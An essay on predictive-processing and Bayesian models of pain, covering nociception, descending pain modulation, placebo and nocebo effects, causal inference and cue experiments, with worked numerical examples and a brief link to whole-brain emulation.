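# Pain as the Brain's Inference: Predictive-Processing Accounts and What They Imply for Brain Emulation

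## Pain, nociception and the idea of perception as inference

According to predictive-processing accounts of pain, the brain combines its expectations about the state of the body with signals from the body's nerves, and the pain a person feels is its best guess about how much threat the body is under. The more familiar view is that tissue damage sets off a signal that travels up the nerves, and the person feels pain in proportion to the signal's strength.

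The view of pain as a gauge of bodily damage poorly explains even fairly ordinary facts. *Pain: A Statistical Account* (Tabor, Thacker and colleagues, 2017) cites laboratory experiments in which the same harmful stimulus hurts the same person by very different amounts on different occasions. Doctors who scan arthritic knees find that the visible damage is a poor guide to how much the knee hurts. *Descending Pain Modulation Across Pain States* (Almeida and Tavares, 2026), a review of the nerve circuits that increase and reduce pain, begins by denying that pain is a fixed readout of signals from the body. But one can reject the gauge view without accepting that the brain performs anything like statistical inference, and much of the argument over these theories is about how far the evidence supports that further claim.

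### Pain and nociception

The standard definition of pain comes from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), a professional body for pain researchers and clinicians. Since 2020 it has defined pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that is "associated with, or resembling that associated with, actual or potential tissue damage". *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) describes the two years of argument behind this wording. The previous definition, from 1979, covered experiences "described in terms of" tissue damage, and critics complained that this excluded those who cannot describe their experiences, such as newborn babies and most animals. The word "resembling" removed the need for speech. Like the old definition, the new one allows that a person with no injury can be in pain, provided the experience is like the one that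 injuries bring.

A note attached to the definition adds that pain "cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons". The task force had first proposed a stronger claim, that the experience of pain cannot be reduced to activity in sensory pathways. Feedback on the draft included the objection that this was imprecise, because recent studies suggested that patterns of activity across the brain might predict pain over and above the input from the body. The narrower final wording rules out inferring pain from sensory neurons alone, but leaves open the possibility of inferring it from activity in the brain as a whole.

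Sensory neurons carry out nociception, which the IASP defines as "the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli". A noxious stimulus is one that damages normal tissue or threatens to, and a nociceptive signal is activity in the nerve pathways that carry information about such damage. Nociception can occur without the person feeling anything. *Legal and ethical issues of using brain imaging to diagnose pain* gives the example of a patient under anaesthesia, who feels no pain even though researchers can still record nociceptive activity in the brain. Van Strien and Hollmann (2025) note in *Pain Perception and Modulation* that nociception often works below awareness, prompting people to shift their posture before any harm is done.

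So nociception can happen without pain. Whether pain can happen without nociception is much harder to settle. Van Strien and Hollmann think it can, and give phantom limb pain (pain felt in a limb that is no longer there) as their example. Others reply that the cut nerves in the stump may still be firing. Doctors also recognise nociplastic pain, which arises from altered nociception with no clear evidence of tissue damage or nerve disease. Fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain, is the usual example. Such patients have pain without visible injury, which is easy to confuse with pain without a nociceptive signal.

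### The route up to the brain and the route back down

The upward route starts at the nociceptors, sensory neurons that convert intense heat, pressure or chemical irritation into electrical impulses. *A Comprehensive Review of Pain Interference on Postural Control* describes their two main classes. A-delta fibres have an insulating sheath and produce the fast, sharp, well-located "first" pain. C fibres are thinner, have no sheath, and produce the slower, more diffuse pain that follows. In both, a stronger stimulus produces more frequent impulses.

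The impulses arrive at the dorsal horn, a region at the back of the spinal cord. It contains a dense network of small local neurons, some exciting and some inhibiting the cells that project to the brain. What the dorsal horn sends to the brain depends on the balance between them, whereas the gauge picture would have it simply pass the impulses on. Inflammation or nerve injury can upset that balance. Painful things may then hurt more than they normally would (hyperalgesia), or a light touch may start to hurt (allodynia), partly because the dorsal horn no longer keeps touch and harm signals separate.

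From there several tracts run upwards in parallel. The spinothalamic tract goes to the thalamus, which filters and combines sensory signals before they reach the cortex. Other tracts go to the brainstem. One of them ends at the parabrachial complex, a cluster of neurons that signals many kinds of danger and connects to the amygdala, a region involved in fear. The thalamus projects to the somatosensory cortex, which deals mainly with what the sensation is and where it is, and to areas such as the cingulate cortex and the insula, which have more to do with how bad it feels.

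That last division is a textbook simplification. Van Strien and Hollmann warn that these networks are far too interconnected to divide this way, and that people often still feel pain after substantial damage to parts of them. On the current view, no region works exclusively on pain, and each painful experience has its own pattern of activity. This view replaced the idea of a "pain matrix", a fixed set of regions whose joint activity was pain.

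The brain also sends signals down to the spinal cord, and predictive-processing theories rely heavily on this descending pathway. Its best-known part starts at the periaqueductal grey, an area of the midbrain that receives input from the cortex and the amygdala. It projects to the rostral ventromedial medulla, lower in the brainstem, and neurons there project to the dorsal horn. Some of these neurons, called OFF cells, damp nociceptive signals in the spinal cord, while ON cells amplify them. A third group, NEUTRAL cells, has no settled role. Electrical stimulation studies support this account. *Molecular identification of bulbospinal ON neurons by GPER* reports that stimulating the periaqueductal grey relieves pain and quietens nociceptive neurons in the dorsal horn, whereas stimulating the medulla can relieve or worsen pain, depending on the strength of the current and the type of pain.

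Almeida and Tavares describe this as flexible control of gain, meaning how much output the spinal cord produces for a given input. The gain depends on circumstances. An animal that has to escape may do better with the signal turned down, and one nursing a wound with it turned up. The medulla both sends signals to the dorsal horn and receives signals from it, so the control is a loop.

This anatomy gives an expectation in the brain a physical means of changing a nociceptive signal before the signal reaches the brain. It doesn't establish that the brain is estimating anything, because a system that simply turned the signal up or down in response to fear or attention would need much the same wiring.

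### Perception as inference

The further idea that the brain estimates comes from the study of perception in general. Sensory information is noisy and incomplete, so on this view the brain perceives by inferring what is most probably out there. Tabor and colleagues explain this with the example of locating an object by sight and sound.

Suppose a phone is ringing somewhere on a shelf. A glimpse of light suggests that it is 1 metre from the left end, but the sound seems to come from 2 metres along. Neither is exact, but sight is usually better than hearing at locating things, so the best estimate lies between the two and closer to the light. If sight is four times as reliable, in a sense defined in the next paragraph, the best estimate is 1.2 metres. If the room is darkened until only a faint glow is visible, sight becomes less reliable and the best estimate moves towards the sound.

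"Reliable" here means precise. Precision is the inverse of variance, or how tightly a source of information clusters around its central value, and it determines how much weight each source gets. Precision is different from the conscious feeling of being sure, for which Zamfira, Fassina and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "confidence" in *Placebo and nocebo effects on pain*. They say the role of confidence in these models is still debated.

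Background knowledge also affects the estimate, such as knowing that the phone's owner usually leaves it at the left end of the shelf. That expectation, held before any light or sound arrives, is the prior. It is a probability distribution that covers every position on the shelf but gives more weight to the left. If the prior is about as precise as the sound, it pulls the estimate back from 1.2 metres to 1 metre. The likelihood is how probable this glimpse and this sound would be for each place where the phone might lie. People often confuse it with the probability that the phone is in each place, given the glimpse and the sound. Combining the prior with the likelihood gives the posterior, the updated estimate, which then serves as the prior for the next signal.

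To do this, the brain needs stored knowledge of how a phone at each position would look and sound. This knowledge is called the generative model, an internal model of what causes sensory signals, which the brain uses to predict them. A prediction error is the difference between the predicted signal and the one received. Most of this processing, if it happens at all, happens outside awareness, even though words like "expects" and "predicts" suggest conscious thought.

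Predictive processing adds a claim about how the nervous system carries out the calculation. *Analgesia for the Bayesian Brain* (Lersch, Frickmann and colleagues, 2023) applies this claim to the pain pathway. In its model, each level sends a prediction to the level below, where it is compared with the incoming signal. Whatever the prediction failed to account for goes back up as prediction error, and the level above revises its estimate. The descending pathways would then carry predictions and the ascending ones errors. This fits the anatomy neatly, perhaps a little too neatly. Lersch and colleagues present the model as a simplified scaffold for clinicians, built from the literature and their own considerations, so it is not direct evidence of what those fibres carry.

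On this account of pain, the brain estimates the state of the body, and in particular how much danger the body is in. The prior might be a patient's expectation that the dentist's drill will hurt. The nociceptive signal and the whine of the drill are both evidence. How painful the treatment feels would depend on the prior and the evidence, each weighted by its precision.

### Two versions of the claim

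Placebo and nocebo effects made this way of thinking attractive. Placebo hypoalgesia, which many researchers call placebo analgesia, is a reduction in pain that comes from expecting or having learned that a treatment relieves it. Nocebo hyperalgesia is an increase in pain that comes from expecting or having learned that a treatment or situation makes it worse. The drug's chemistry doesn't explain the change in either case. These effects can also occur with real drugs. Zamfira and colleagues cite evidence that drugs that relieve symptoms do much less when patients receive them without knowing it, so part of a working painkiller's effect seems to depend on the patient knowing they have had it.

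In terms of inference, an expectation of relief lowers the posterior estimate of pain and an expectation of harm raises it, and a more precise expectation has a larger effect. The theory has a weaker and a stronger version, and placebo effects mainly support the weaker one, so they don't prove the theory.

The weak thesis is that expectation modulates pain, so a nociceptive signal hurts more or less depending on what the person expects. This is compatible with viewing the brain as an adjustable amplifier of incoming signals, and the descending pathways may be where the adjustment happens.

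The strong thesis is that pain *is* the posterior estimate. The nociceptive signal is then one piece of evidence among several, usually the most important, and an estimate of serious threat could in principle form without it. Tabor and colleagues lean towards this view, writing that cues can evoke pain even without a noxious stimulus. Zamfira and colleagues agree that this happens and give hypnotic suggestion and nocebo procedures as examples. The strong thesis matters for whole-brain emulation, which is software that reproduces a particular brain's function by modelling its neurons and their connections. If the thesis is true, an emulated brain might be in pain even if it never receives a nociceptive signal.

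Even on the strong thesis, pain without a nociceptive signal should be hard to produce, because inactivity in a working nerve is evidence that the body is unhurt. If the generative model predicts a burst of nociceptive activity whenever the body is hurt, then a quiet nerve produces a prediction error when the brain expects harm, and the error shifts the estimate towards safety. A person would still feel pain only if they had a very precise expectation of harm or their brain gave very little weight to the nerve's inactivity. If the nerve is missing, the brain may not treat the lack of input as evidence.

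Cohen, Weisman and Quintner reject the strong thesis. In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, they argue that nociception is necessary for pain, though not sufficient. Cohen co-authored the 2020 paper on the definition, but he and his colleagues now think its use of the word "resembling" is too permissive. They rely on their earlier review, which found no confident clinical or laboratory demonstration of pain without nociception. In their view, the cases people usually cite show pain without an obvious injury, but not pain without nociception.

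This is a serious challenge, and I think most of it holds, but Cohen and colleagues widen the meaning of nociception to make their claim cover nociplastic pain. They define it as the activation of a whole "nociceptive apparatus", which includes parts of the immune system. *Pain needs nociception*, Ingraham's sympathetic summary of their review, reports that the apparatus also extends into the brain. If activity inside the brain can count as nociception, a defender of the strong thesis might agree that pain always involves it. The real disagreement is over the narrower claim that a signal must arrive from the body's nerves before anything can hurt.

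## How the models compute pain from expectation and signal

Whether pain needs a signal from the nerves depends partly on what the brain does with a signal that is weak, vague or missing. Predictive-processing theories answer with a calculation, which anyone can work through with ordinary arithmetic. It starts from Bayes' rule, a theorem about how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. Büchel, Geuter and colleagues (2014), in *Placebo Analgesia*, write the rule for pain as follows:

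p(pain | sensory input) ∝ p(pain) × p(sensory input | pain)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The posterior is on the left, and the prior and the likelihood are on the right. To apply the rule, a model multiplies, for each possible level of pain, the probability of that level before the input arrived by the probability of this input at that level. It then scales the products so that they add up to one.

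### The weighted average

The rule becomes much simpler when the prior and the likelihood are both Gaussian, meaning bell-shaped curves that a mean and a standard deviation (SD) describe completely. The posterior is then Gaussian as well, and its mean is a weighted average:

posterior = (w₁ × expected pain + w₂ × signal) ÷ (w₁ + w₂)

Here w₁ is the precision of the expectation and w₂ is the precision of the signal. Each equals 1/SD².

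Suppose a heat probe produces a signal worth 50 on a scale from 0 (no pain) to 100 (the worst pain imaginable), with an SD of 10, and the person expects 70. If the expectation also has an SD of 10, the two weights are equal and the pain comes out at 60. If the expectation is vaguer, with an SD of 20, its weight drops from 1/100 to 1/400, a quarter of the signal's weight, and the pain comes out at 54.

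One can also write the same sum as a correction to the expectation:

posterior = expected pain + k × (signal − expected pain)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and k is the signal's share of the total weight, w₂ ÷ (w₁ + w₂). In the example the error is −20. When the two precisions are equal, k is one half and the estimate falls by 10. With the vaguer expectation, k is four fifths and the estimate falls by 16.

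Combining the two sources always makes the estimate more precise, because their precisions add up, but not always more accurate. Two sources with SDs of 10 give a posterior with an SD of about 7, yet if 50 was the right answer, the expectation of 70 made the estimate worse. Tabor and Burr, in *Bayesian learning models of pain*, stress that an optimal estimate in this sense can still be wrong. Averaging improves accuracy over many occasions if the person's expectations are usually about right.

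A person asked to rate their pain gives one number, so a model has to reduce the posterior curve to a single value. Some modellers use a value other than the mean. *A Bayesian Perspective on Sensory and Cognitive Integration in Pain Perception* (Anchisi and Zanon, 2015) uses Bayesian decision theory, which also takes into account how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If overlooking an injury is worse than a false alarm, the best answer lies above the mean. Someone whose posterior mean is 60 might then answer 65, and a researcher who assumed the rating was the mean would conclude that the person had expected more pain than they really did.

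### Placebo and nocebo effects from one formula

In the example, an expectation of 70 raised the pain from 50 to 60, which is a nocebo effect. A placebo effect occurs if the person instead expects 30 because they have just taken what they believe is a painkiller. The pain then drops to 40 if the expectation has an SD of 10, but only to 46 if the SD is 20. A person with no particular expectation has a flat prior, which carries no weight, so the pain stays at 50.

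Büchel and colleagues use this to explain a study of patients who received an inert infusion. The experimenters told some patients that it was a powerful painkiller, and others that it was either a powerful painkiller or a placebo. The first group needed less medication, which the experimenters took as a larger placebo effect. Büchel and colleagues think the definite instruction created a more precise expectation. But the vaguer instruction also gave patients reason to expect less relief on average. Büchel and colleagues partly concede this, noting that they could have drawn the vaguer expectation with a second peak, for no relief at all. The study therefore can't show that greater precision caused the larger effect.

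In general, a single pain rating isn't enough to identify the expectation and SD that produced it. For example, a pain of 54 could come from an expectation of 70 with an SD of 20 or from an expectation of 58 with an SD of 10.

In an experiment by Colloca and Benedetti, which Büchel and colleagues also discuss, volunteers learned to expect mild pain after a "treatment" cue and stronger pain after a control cue. They rated the pain at about 1 and about 6 respectively, because the experimenters had lowered the stimulus on the treatment trials. When the experimenters then made the stimuli equal, the ratings after the two cues still differed by 3.5. Büchel and colleagues treat 3.5 as the pain rating itself, which is halfway between 1 and 6 and would mean that expectation and signal had equal weight. This appears to be a mistake, since 3.5 is the difference between the two ratings. If the control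 trials still scored about 6, the treatment trials scored about 2.5, and the expectation carried roughly 70% of the weight. Four to seven days later the difference had shrunk to 2, which would put the expectation's share at about 40%. Büchel and colleagues allow that the expectation may have become either less precise or less optimistic, and the data fit both explanations.

They therefore propose experiments that vary the size and the precision of an expectation separately. In one design, the stimulus stays at 60 and volunteers expect either 40 or 50, with high or low precision. In another, the expectation stays fixed while the stimulus becomes more or less variable. According to the formula, placebo effects should be largest when the pain signal is least precise. If the signal of 50 has an SD of 20, an expectation of 30 with an SD of 10 brings the pain down to 34. Büchel and colleagues cite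 a meta-analysis that found larger placebo effects with longer stimuli, and suggest that people may find a long stimulus harder to sum up in one rating. These experiments are difficult to run because, as Zamfira and colleagues point out, inducing an expectation is much easier than changing only its weight.

The formula also treats placebo and nocebo effects as symmetric. Expectations of 30 and 70 are equally far from a signal of 50, so with equal precision they shift the pain by the same amount in opposite directions. Zamfira and colleagues report that nocebo effects are generally more robust and last longer than placebo effects, and that they depend on partly different brain processes. A modeller can reproduce the asymmetry by assuming that expectations of harm are more precise than expectations of relief, but the model doesn't explain why they would be.

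### When a cue stops counting

Tabor and colleagues apply the same calculation to cues that arrive together with the pain. A nociceptive signal and a red light, which people associate with heat and danger, are both noisy indications of how much threat the body is under, and the brain averages them much as it averages the sight and sound of the phone on the shelf. (Their printed equation appears to swap the two weights, giving the noisier cue more influence, but their text and diagrams have them the right way round.) The arithmetic is the same whether the 70 in the earlier example comes from a memory, a doctor's warning or a red light.

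People have to work out whether two pieces of information are related before they combine them. Tabor and colleagues call this causal inference and suggest that placebo and nocebo effects depend on it. Simple averaging omits this step, so the further a cue is from the signal, the more it moves the estimate. An absurd cue would then have more effect than a sensible one, which is implausible.

The mathematics comes from *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Körding, Beierholm and colleagues, 2007). In the experiment, 19 people saw brief flashes and heard brief tones, each at one of five positions, and reported where both had been. The flash pulled the reported position of the tone towards it, but less strongly when the two were far apart. A model with four adjustable numbers accounted for 97% of the variance in the responses. In this model, the observer estimates how likely it is that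 one event caused both the flash and the tone, rather than two separate events. That probability depends on how common single causes are in general and on how far apart the flash and the tone seem to be. A large gap makes a single cause less likely, because one event could produce it only through an unusually large error in seeing or hearing. A model in which the observer always combined the flash and the tone fitted the data far worse.

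The same calculation works for pain. In this illustrative example, the signal is again 50 with an SD of 10, and the cue is equally precise. A single cause and separate causes are equally likely beforehand, and an unrelated cue could point anywhere on the scale.

| Pain the cue implies | Simple average | Probability of a single cause | Estimate with causal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | 69% | 53 |
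| 70 | 60 | 51% | 55 |
| 80 | 65 | 23% | 53 |
| 90 | 70 | 5% | 51 |

The last column combines the simple average and the unaltered signal, weighted by the probability of a single cause. The cue's effect grows at first and then shrinks almost to zero.

*Modeling the Perception of Audiovisual Distance* describes another strategy, in which the observer adopts the more probable explanation and ignores the other. Under this strategy, a cue of 70 in the table would have its full effect and bring the pain to 60, while a cue of 80 would have no effect. So even researchers who agree on causal inference can disagree about whether a cue loses its influence gradually or suddenly.

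Tabor and colleagues propose a test in which participants would first learn to associate colours with temperatures. The experimenters would then mismatch them, for example by pairing a red cue with 41°C and a blue one with 49°C. As the mismatch grows, participants should come to treat colour and heat as having separate causes, and the colour should stop affecting their pain. This is a good test because simple averaging predicts the opposite. It works only if the researchers estimate in advance how readily participants assume a single cause. Otherwise they can explain any result, by saying that participants combined the cue with the signal if it affected their pain and kept the two apart if it didn't.

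Büchel and colleagues expect something similar with placebo treatments. If volunteers learn to expect relief from a treatment while receiving a very weak stimulus, and then receive a very strong one, they may replace the hypothesis "this cream relieves pain" with "they have tricked me", which explains the strong pain far better. The placebo effect would then disappear.

Causal inference also offers an explanation of why placebo effects exist. Tabor and colleagues compare them to perceptual illusions. On this account, placebo effects are a by-product of a way of combining information that generally works well, so they needn't benefit anyone in themselves.

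### Predictions down, errors up

Büchel and colleagues propose predictive coding to explain what the neurons are doing, which the account so far leaves out. In this scheme, predictions descend and errors ascend. Lersch and colleagues later set it out for clinicians.

A volunteer with a placebo cream on her arm expects the next heat pulse to be mild. On the main route that Büchel and colleagues describe, such predictions start in the rostral anterior cingulate cortex and pass down through the periaqueductal grey and the medulla to the dorsal horn. The posterior at each level serves as the prior for the level below, and the model as a whole starts with genetic influences and then learns from experience. Each prediction also has to include a precision, which determines how much weight the level below gives it.

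When the pulse arrives, the dorsal horn sends only the prediction error upward, and the levels above revise their estimates and send new predictions down. Over time, the errors also change the model, which is how the volunteer learns whether the cream works. Büchel and colleagues cite an experiment in which four learning trials produced a stronger and longer-lasting placebo effect than one. They think repetition had made the expectation more precise.

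The models require connections that run in both directions, and these mostly exist. The medulla projects back to the periaqueductal grey, which projects back to the cortex. The periaqueductal grey, the best-known source of pain control, also responds strongly to painful stimuli. Büchel and colleagues conclude that the "ascending" and "descending" pain systems are one looped system. They acknowledge that the dorsal horn has only light connections to the medulla, but suggest other upward routes may make up for this.

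They also cite evidence that placebo effects disappear when magnetic stimulation or Alzheimer's disease disrupts the prefrontal cortex. In their model, predictions then no longer reach the lower levels, so more of the incoming signal counts as error and the pain is worse. But the brain could equally be amplifying the incoming signal, with the prefrontal cortex reducing the amplification, and disrupting the prefrontal cortex would have the same result.

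In predictive coding, the physical form of precision is usually the gain on the neurons that signal errors, meaning how strongly they respond to a given mismatch. Büchel and colleagues suggest that neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond, set this gain, and that the body's own opioids do so between the midbrain and the spinal cord. They accept the standard view that these opioids relieve pain, but think the opioids also signal how precise a prediction is.

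Büchel and colleagues base their argument on experiments in which a harmless cue comes to predict a shock. Naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, speeds up this learning, but it also slows people's or animals' learning that the shock has stopped coming. The simplest explanation for the faster learning is that the shock hurts more without opioids and so is more surprising. This can't explain the slower learning, because once the shocks stop there is no pain for opioids to relieve. So opioids must affect something besides the pain of the shock, and the researchers think it is the prediction. Their argument also holds that opioids affect the prediction's precision in particular, which this evidence does not show.

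If opioids set precision, naloxone should make an expectation of relief less precise without removing it. In the earlier example, raising the SD of the expectation from 10 to 20 would shrink the placebo effect from 10 points to 4. This fits studies in which naloxone reduced placebo effects but didn't abolish them. In other studies naloxone made no difference, and Büchel and colleagues suggest that other chemicals, such as cannabinoids or dopamine, may set the precision in those cases. Because several chemicals might set precision, no result with a single drug could be strong evidence against the proposal.

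Büchel and colleagues describe their account of how neurons implement the model as speculative, and their suggestion about which signals carry the prediction and which carry its precision as "obviously speculative". They limit the framework to acute pain in healthy people, although some of their examples come from patients.

An older objection to placebo research is that an inert treatment changes only what people are willing to call pain. Büchel and colleagues reply that a processing hierarchy has no clear point where sensing ends and deciding begins, so one can't meaningfully separate a change in feeling from a change in judgement. They may be right, but their reply makes their theory harder to test. It also doesn't address whether the treatment makes the pain hurt less, which is what a patient most wants to know.

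### What is computed and how neurons compute it

Predictive coding and Bayesian inference are distinct, though they often appear together. In the Bayesian account, the pain estimate is a weighted average of expectation and signal, and predictive coding is one procedure for computing it.

In the equations of *Hybrid predictive coding*, the current estimate produces two errors: its distance from the signal and its distance from the prior. The procedure divides each error by the corresponding variance and adjusts the estimate until the two results balance. If the estimate starts at the expectation of 70, with the signal at 50 and both SDs at 10, it matches the prior but is 20 away from the signal, so it moves down. It stops at 60, where it is 10 away from each. If the expectation has an SD of 20 instead, the estimate stops at 54, which is 4 from the signal and 16 from the prior, because 4/100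 equals 16/400. Both answers match the earlier ones, though the procedure doesn't use the formula for the average.

Other procedures would give the same answers. For instance, neurons could carry the signal and the expectation separately, without computing errors, and a later stage could add them with suitable weights. Lengyel and Aitchison (2017), in *With or without you*, point out that the brain could carry out Bayesian inference in many ways, and that predictive coding can serve other purposes. A system might send predictions down and errors up just to avoid transmitting the same information twice, and it might weight them badly. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2012), in *When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesian?*, question the common assumption that a brain built for predictive coding can efficiently perform full Bayesian inference.

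Bayesian integration and predictive coding need different evidence. If pain ratings move towards an expectation, and move further when the expectation is more precise, that supports Bayesian integration, but it doesn't show that any neuron signals a prediction error. Finding neurons that respond more to unexpected pain would support predictive coding, but wouldn't show that the brain gives the expectation and the sensory signal the right weights.

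Büchel and colleagues suggest an imaging experiment to test predictive coding specifically. Volunteers would receive either painful or non-painful heat, with a low, medium or high expectation of pain. If predictive coding is right, activity in a pain-specific brain area should combine a prediction and an error. With painful heat, a higher expectation means a larger prediction but a smaller error, so total activity should stay about the same. With non-painful heat, there is no unexpected pain to signal, so activity should rise with expectation. Büchel and colleagues acknowledge that if the area also responds to non-painful heat, the two conditions will look the same and the experiment won't test predictive coding.

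### Symptoms without detectable disease

The models so far concern a person who receives a painful stimulus and has some expectation about it. Ongaro and Kaptchuk's *Symptom perception, placebo effects, and the Bayesian brain* extends the idea to patients whose doctors can find nothing wrong. Healthy people's bodies constantly produce small aches and flutters that go unnoticed. On the paper's account, the brain's hypothesis that the body is healthy predicts some variation in these signals, which the brain treats as noise. When the signals vary too much for this hypothesis to explain, the brain looks for another. The person feels a symptom when the hypothesis that something is wrong leaves the least prediction error.

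Bayes' rule still applies to a choice between hypotheses like this one, though the weighted average doesn't. Ongaro and Kaptchuk give no numbers, so suppose that a certain kind of backache occurs on 10% of days in people with healthy backs and on 60% of days in people with injured ones. After feeling this ache, someone who had put the chance of an injury at 5% should raise it to 24%, and someone who had put it at 50% should raise it to 86%. They have the same ache, but only the second person now has good reason, given their prior belief, to think their back is injured.

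Ongaro and Kaptchuk use the same idea to explain why pain follows injury closely in some cases and not in others. A sudden, unfamiliar injury produces a strong, unambiguous signal that quickly overturns the brain's hypothesis that the body is healthy. Many long-lasting symptoms come with vague and shifting signals, so expectation has more influence on what the person feels. The brain may even reduce prediction error by producing the signals it expects, for example by tensing the stomach, which is called active inference. Medically explained and unexplained symptoms would then lie on a continuum and feel equally real, because the same process produces both.

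Ongaro and Kaptchuk's account is an appealing way to think about patients whom doctors have too often dismissed, but they briefly review other people's findings and don't fit a model to any patient's data. They explain chronic pain as the brain misinterpreting slight, harmless changes in the body's signals, so their argument mostly concerns pain without detectable disease, not pain without any input from the nerves.

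### What is being estimated

The theories also differ on what the brain is estimating, though their shared vocabulary tends to hide this. Büchel and colleagues put pain itself into Bayes' rule. Taken literally, this is odd, because the rule infers a hidden cause from its effects. The term p(sensory input | pain) would therefore make pain a cause of the nerve signal, whereas on these theories pain is supposed to be the result of the calculation. Ongaro and Kaptchuk run into the same difficulty when they write that we feel pain "because we predict that we are in pain", since the prediction has to be about something other than pain.

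In Büchel and colleagues' worked examples, the brain in effect estimates the intensity of the stimulus, expressed as the rating the person would give it if they had no expectation. On the most charitable reading of Ongaro and Kaptchuk, the brain estimates the probability that something abnormal is happening in the body. This is different from intensity, since a person can be certain of an injury as minor as a paper cut. Tabor and colleagues, and Tabor and Burr, propose that the brain estimates the threat to the body.

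Intensity and threat usually go together, but not always. A volunteer who knows that a laboratory heat probe can't burn her may judge it very hot but not dangerous. A man who learns from a scan that an artery in his abdomen could burst has excellent evidence of a grave threat to his body, yet he may feel no pain. A defender of the threat account can reply that the estimate of threat is unconscious, and that quiet nerves count as evidence of safety. But patients are also conscious of what a doctor tells them about a pill, and such remarks do change pain. The defender still needs to explain why the remark about the pill affects the estimate when the news about the artery doesn't.

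A model can predict pain intensity correctly without showing that the brain estimates danger. If people who expect 70 and receive 50 report 60, as the formula predicts, this shows that they combine the intensity they expected with the signal from the probe. People might judge the weight of a suitcase in the same way, and that wouldn't suggest they were estimating danger. To support the threat account, an experimenter would have to change how dangerous a stimulus seems while keeping its expected intensity the same. For example, two groups could expect equally strong heat, but only one would believe that their skin burns unusually easily.

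The difference matters most when there is no stimulus. With the expectation of 70 (SD 20) and a nerve signal of 0 (with its usual SD of 10), the formula gives a pain of 14. Causal inference would bring that close to zero, because the signal is so far from the expectation. But if the nerve is missing and the brain gives the absent signal no weight, the formula gives 70. This would be real pain on the threat account, but on the intensity account it might be only a wrong guess about a stimulus. Experiments in which a working nerve always carries a signal can't show which it would be.

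## Experiments with cues: do pain ratings follow Bayes' rule?

Researchers can test the weighted average by giving a cue before a painful stimulus. They first calibrate the heat or electric shock for each volunteer, to learn roughly how that person rates it without a cue. The volunteer then learns that one cue usually comes before strong pain and another before mild pain. On the test trials, the researchers give the same medium stimulus after either cue, without telling the volunteer. Ratings are generally higher after the high-pain cue. Psychologists use the term "assimilation" for this shift towards the expected value.

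Volunteers can learn what cues mean from instructions or from experience. In *Instructions and experiential learning have similar impacts on pain*, the experimenters explained the cues to some volunteers and left others to learn them from experience, and the cues affected pain similarly in both groups. *Expectation generation and its effect on subsequent pain and visual perception* uses cues that are unrelated to the stimulus that follows. Volunteers therefore have no pairing of cue and pain to learn from, so any effect must come from the information on the screen.

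Some cues need no training, because people already associate red with heat and blue with coolness. Tabor and colleagues describe an experiment by Moseley and Arntz (2007) in which volunteers received the same painfully cold stimulus with either a red or a blue light. They rated it as hotter and more painful with the red light, and for some the colour doubled the pain. The doubling in some volunteers doesn't show how large the average effect was. A colour also doesn't imply a particular pain rating, so we can't work out whether the shift was as large as the formula predicts.

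Anchisi and Zanon set up a stricter test. They told 55 volunteers that a device on the ankle would relieve the pain of electric shocks to the foot, and that a green screen meant the device was on and a red one meant it was off. The device did nothing, but the experimenters secretly weakened the shocks on green trials. When they later gave strong shocks with both colours, volunteers still rated the green trials as clearly less painful, both in a group of 24 and in a separate group of 31.

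The group of 31 also received medium shocks, halfway between the strong and weak ones, after a neutral blue screen. In Anchisi and Zanon's model, the prior has two peaks after training, one at each familiar level of pain. A medium shock fits both about equally well, so small random variations in the nerve signal determine which is more probable. If the brain settles on the most probable value, ratings should fall near one level or the other rather than in the middle.

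The ratings did tend to cluster around the two familiar levels. The data were about four times as probable with two clusters as with one, which is fairly modest evidence. The clusters were also more distinct in volunteers with larger placebo effects (a correlation of 0.51). Anchisi and Zanon had used a different block of trials to estimate how strongly the training affected each volunteer, so they hadn't simply fitted the model to the results it was supposed to predict.

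The result is impressive because few people would have guessed it without the model. But the prediction assumes that the brain chooses the highest peak of the distribution. If it took the mean, more of the ratings would fall in the middle. Habit could also explain the result, since volunteers who have spent two blocks of trials using only two parts of a rating scale may keep doing so.

### Does a more precise expectation have more effect?

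Assimilation alone is weak evidence for the formula, because almost any theory on which expectation matters predicts it. A more distinctive prediction of the formula is that a precise expectation shifts pain more than a vague one with the same mean.

A study by Brown and colleagues (2008) supports this. According to *The role of pain expectancy and its confidence in placebo hypoalgesia* (Camerone, Tosi and Romano, 2025), people in that study who confidently expected a strong stimulus felt more pain than those who expected one less confidently. Yoshida and colleagues (2013) found instead that uncertainty increased pain. The formula can explain this when people expect less pain than they get, because a vaguer expectation then reduces the pain less. But it can't explain a general tendency for uncertainty to increase pain.

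The two experiments may have involved different kinds of uncertainty. Anchisi and Zanon point out that Yoshida's volunteers based their expectations on other people's ratings, whereas their own volunteers learned from experience. Hearing that others disagree about how much something hurts could be worrying in itself. When Anchisi and Zanon applied Yoshida's model to their own experiment, it gave no usable predictions for the medium shocks, so the model may not carry over to uncertainty created in a different way.

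Later studies tried to vary precision more directly. Those whose results support the precision claim include Hoskin and colleagues (2019) and Grahl and colleagues (2018), who also recorded brain activity. *A Conceptual Framework for Understanding Patient Expectations in Individualised Anaesthesia and Analgesia* describes what appears to be Hoskin's experiment. In it, 45 volunteers saw pie charts or playing cards that showed the probability of each intensity of shock, then received a mild shock and rated it. The researchers compared six increasingly complex models, starting with one in which only the shock mattered. Another model assumed that volunteers used only the average of the intensities on the cue, and another that they took all the possible intensities into account. This design is a good way to test the theory because two cues can have the same average but different spreads.

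*How the magnitude and precision of pain predictions shape pain experiences* (Derksen, Konttinen and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct failure to find an effect of precision. The researchers gave 30 volunteers a series of moderate shocks. Before each shock, a message gave either a precise prediction, such as "Low pain", or a vague one with the same midpoint, such as "No pain to moderate pain". The predictions had a large effect. Compared with correct predictions, those that were too low reduced pain ratings by 1.4 standard deviations, and those that were too high increased them by 1.7. But vague predictions changed the ratings about as much as precise ones, contrary to the hypothesis the researchers had publicly registered before the study.

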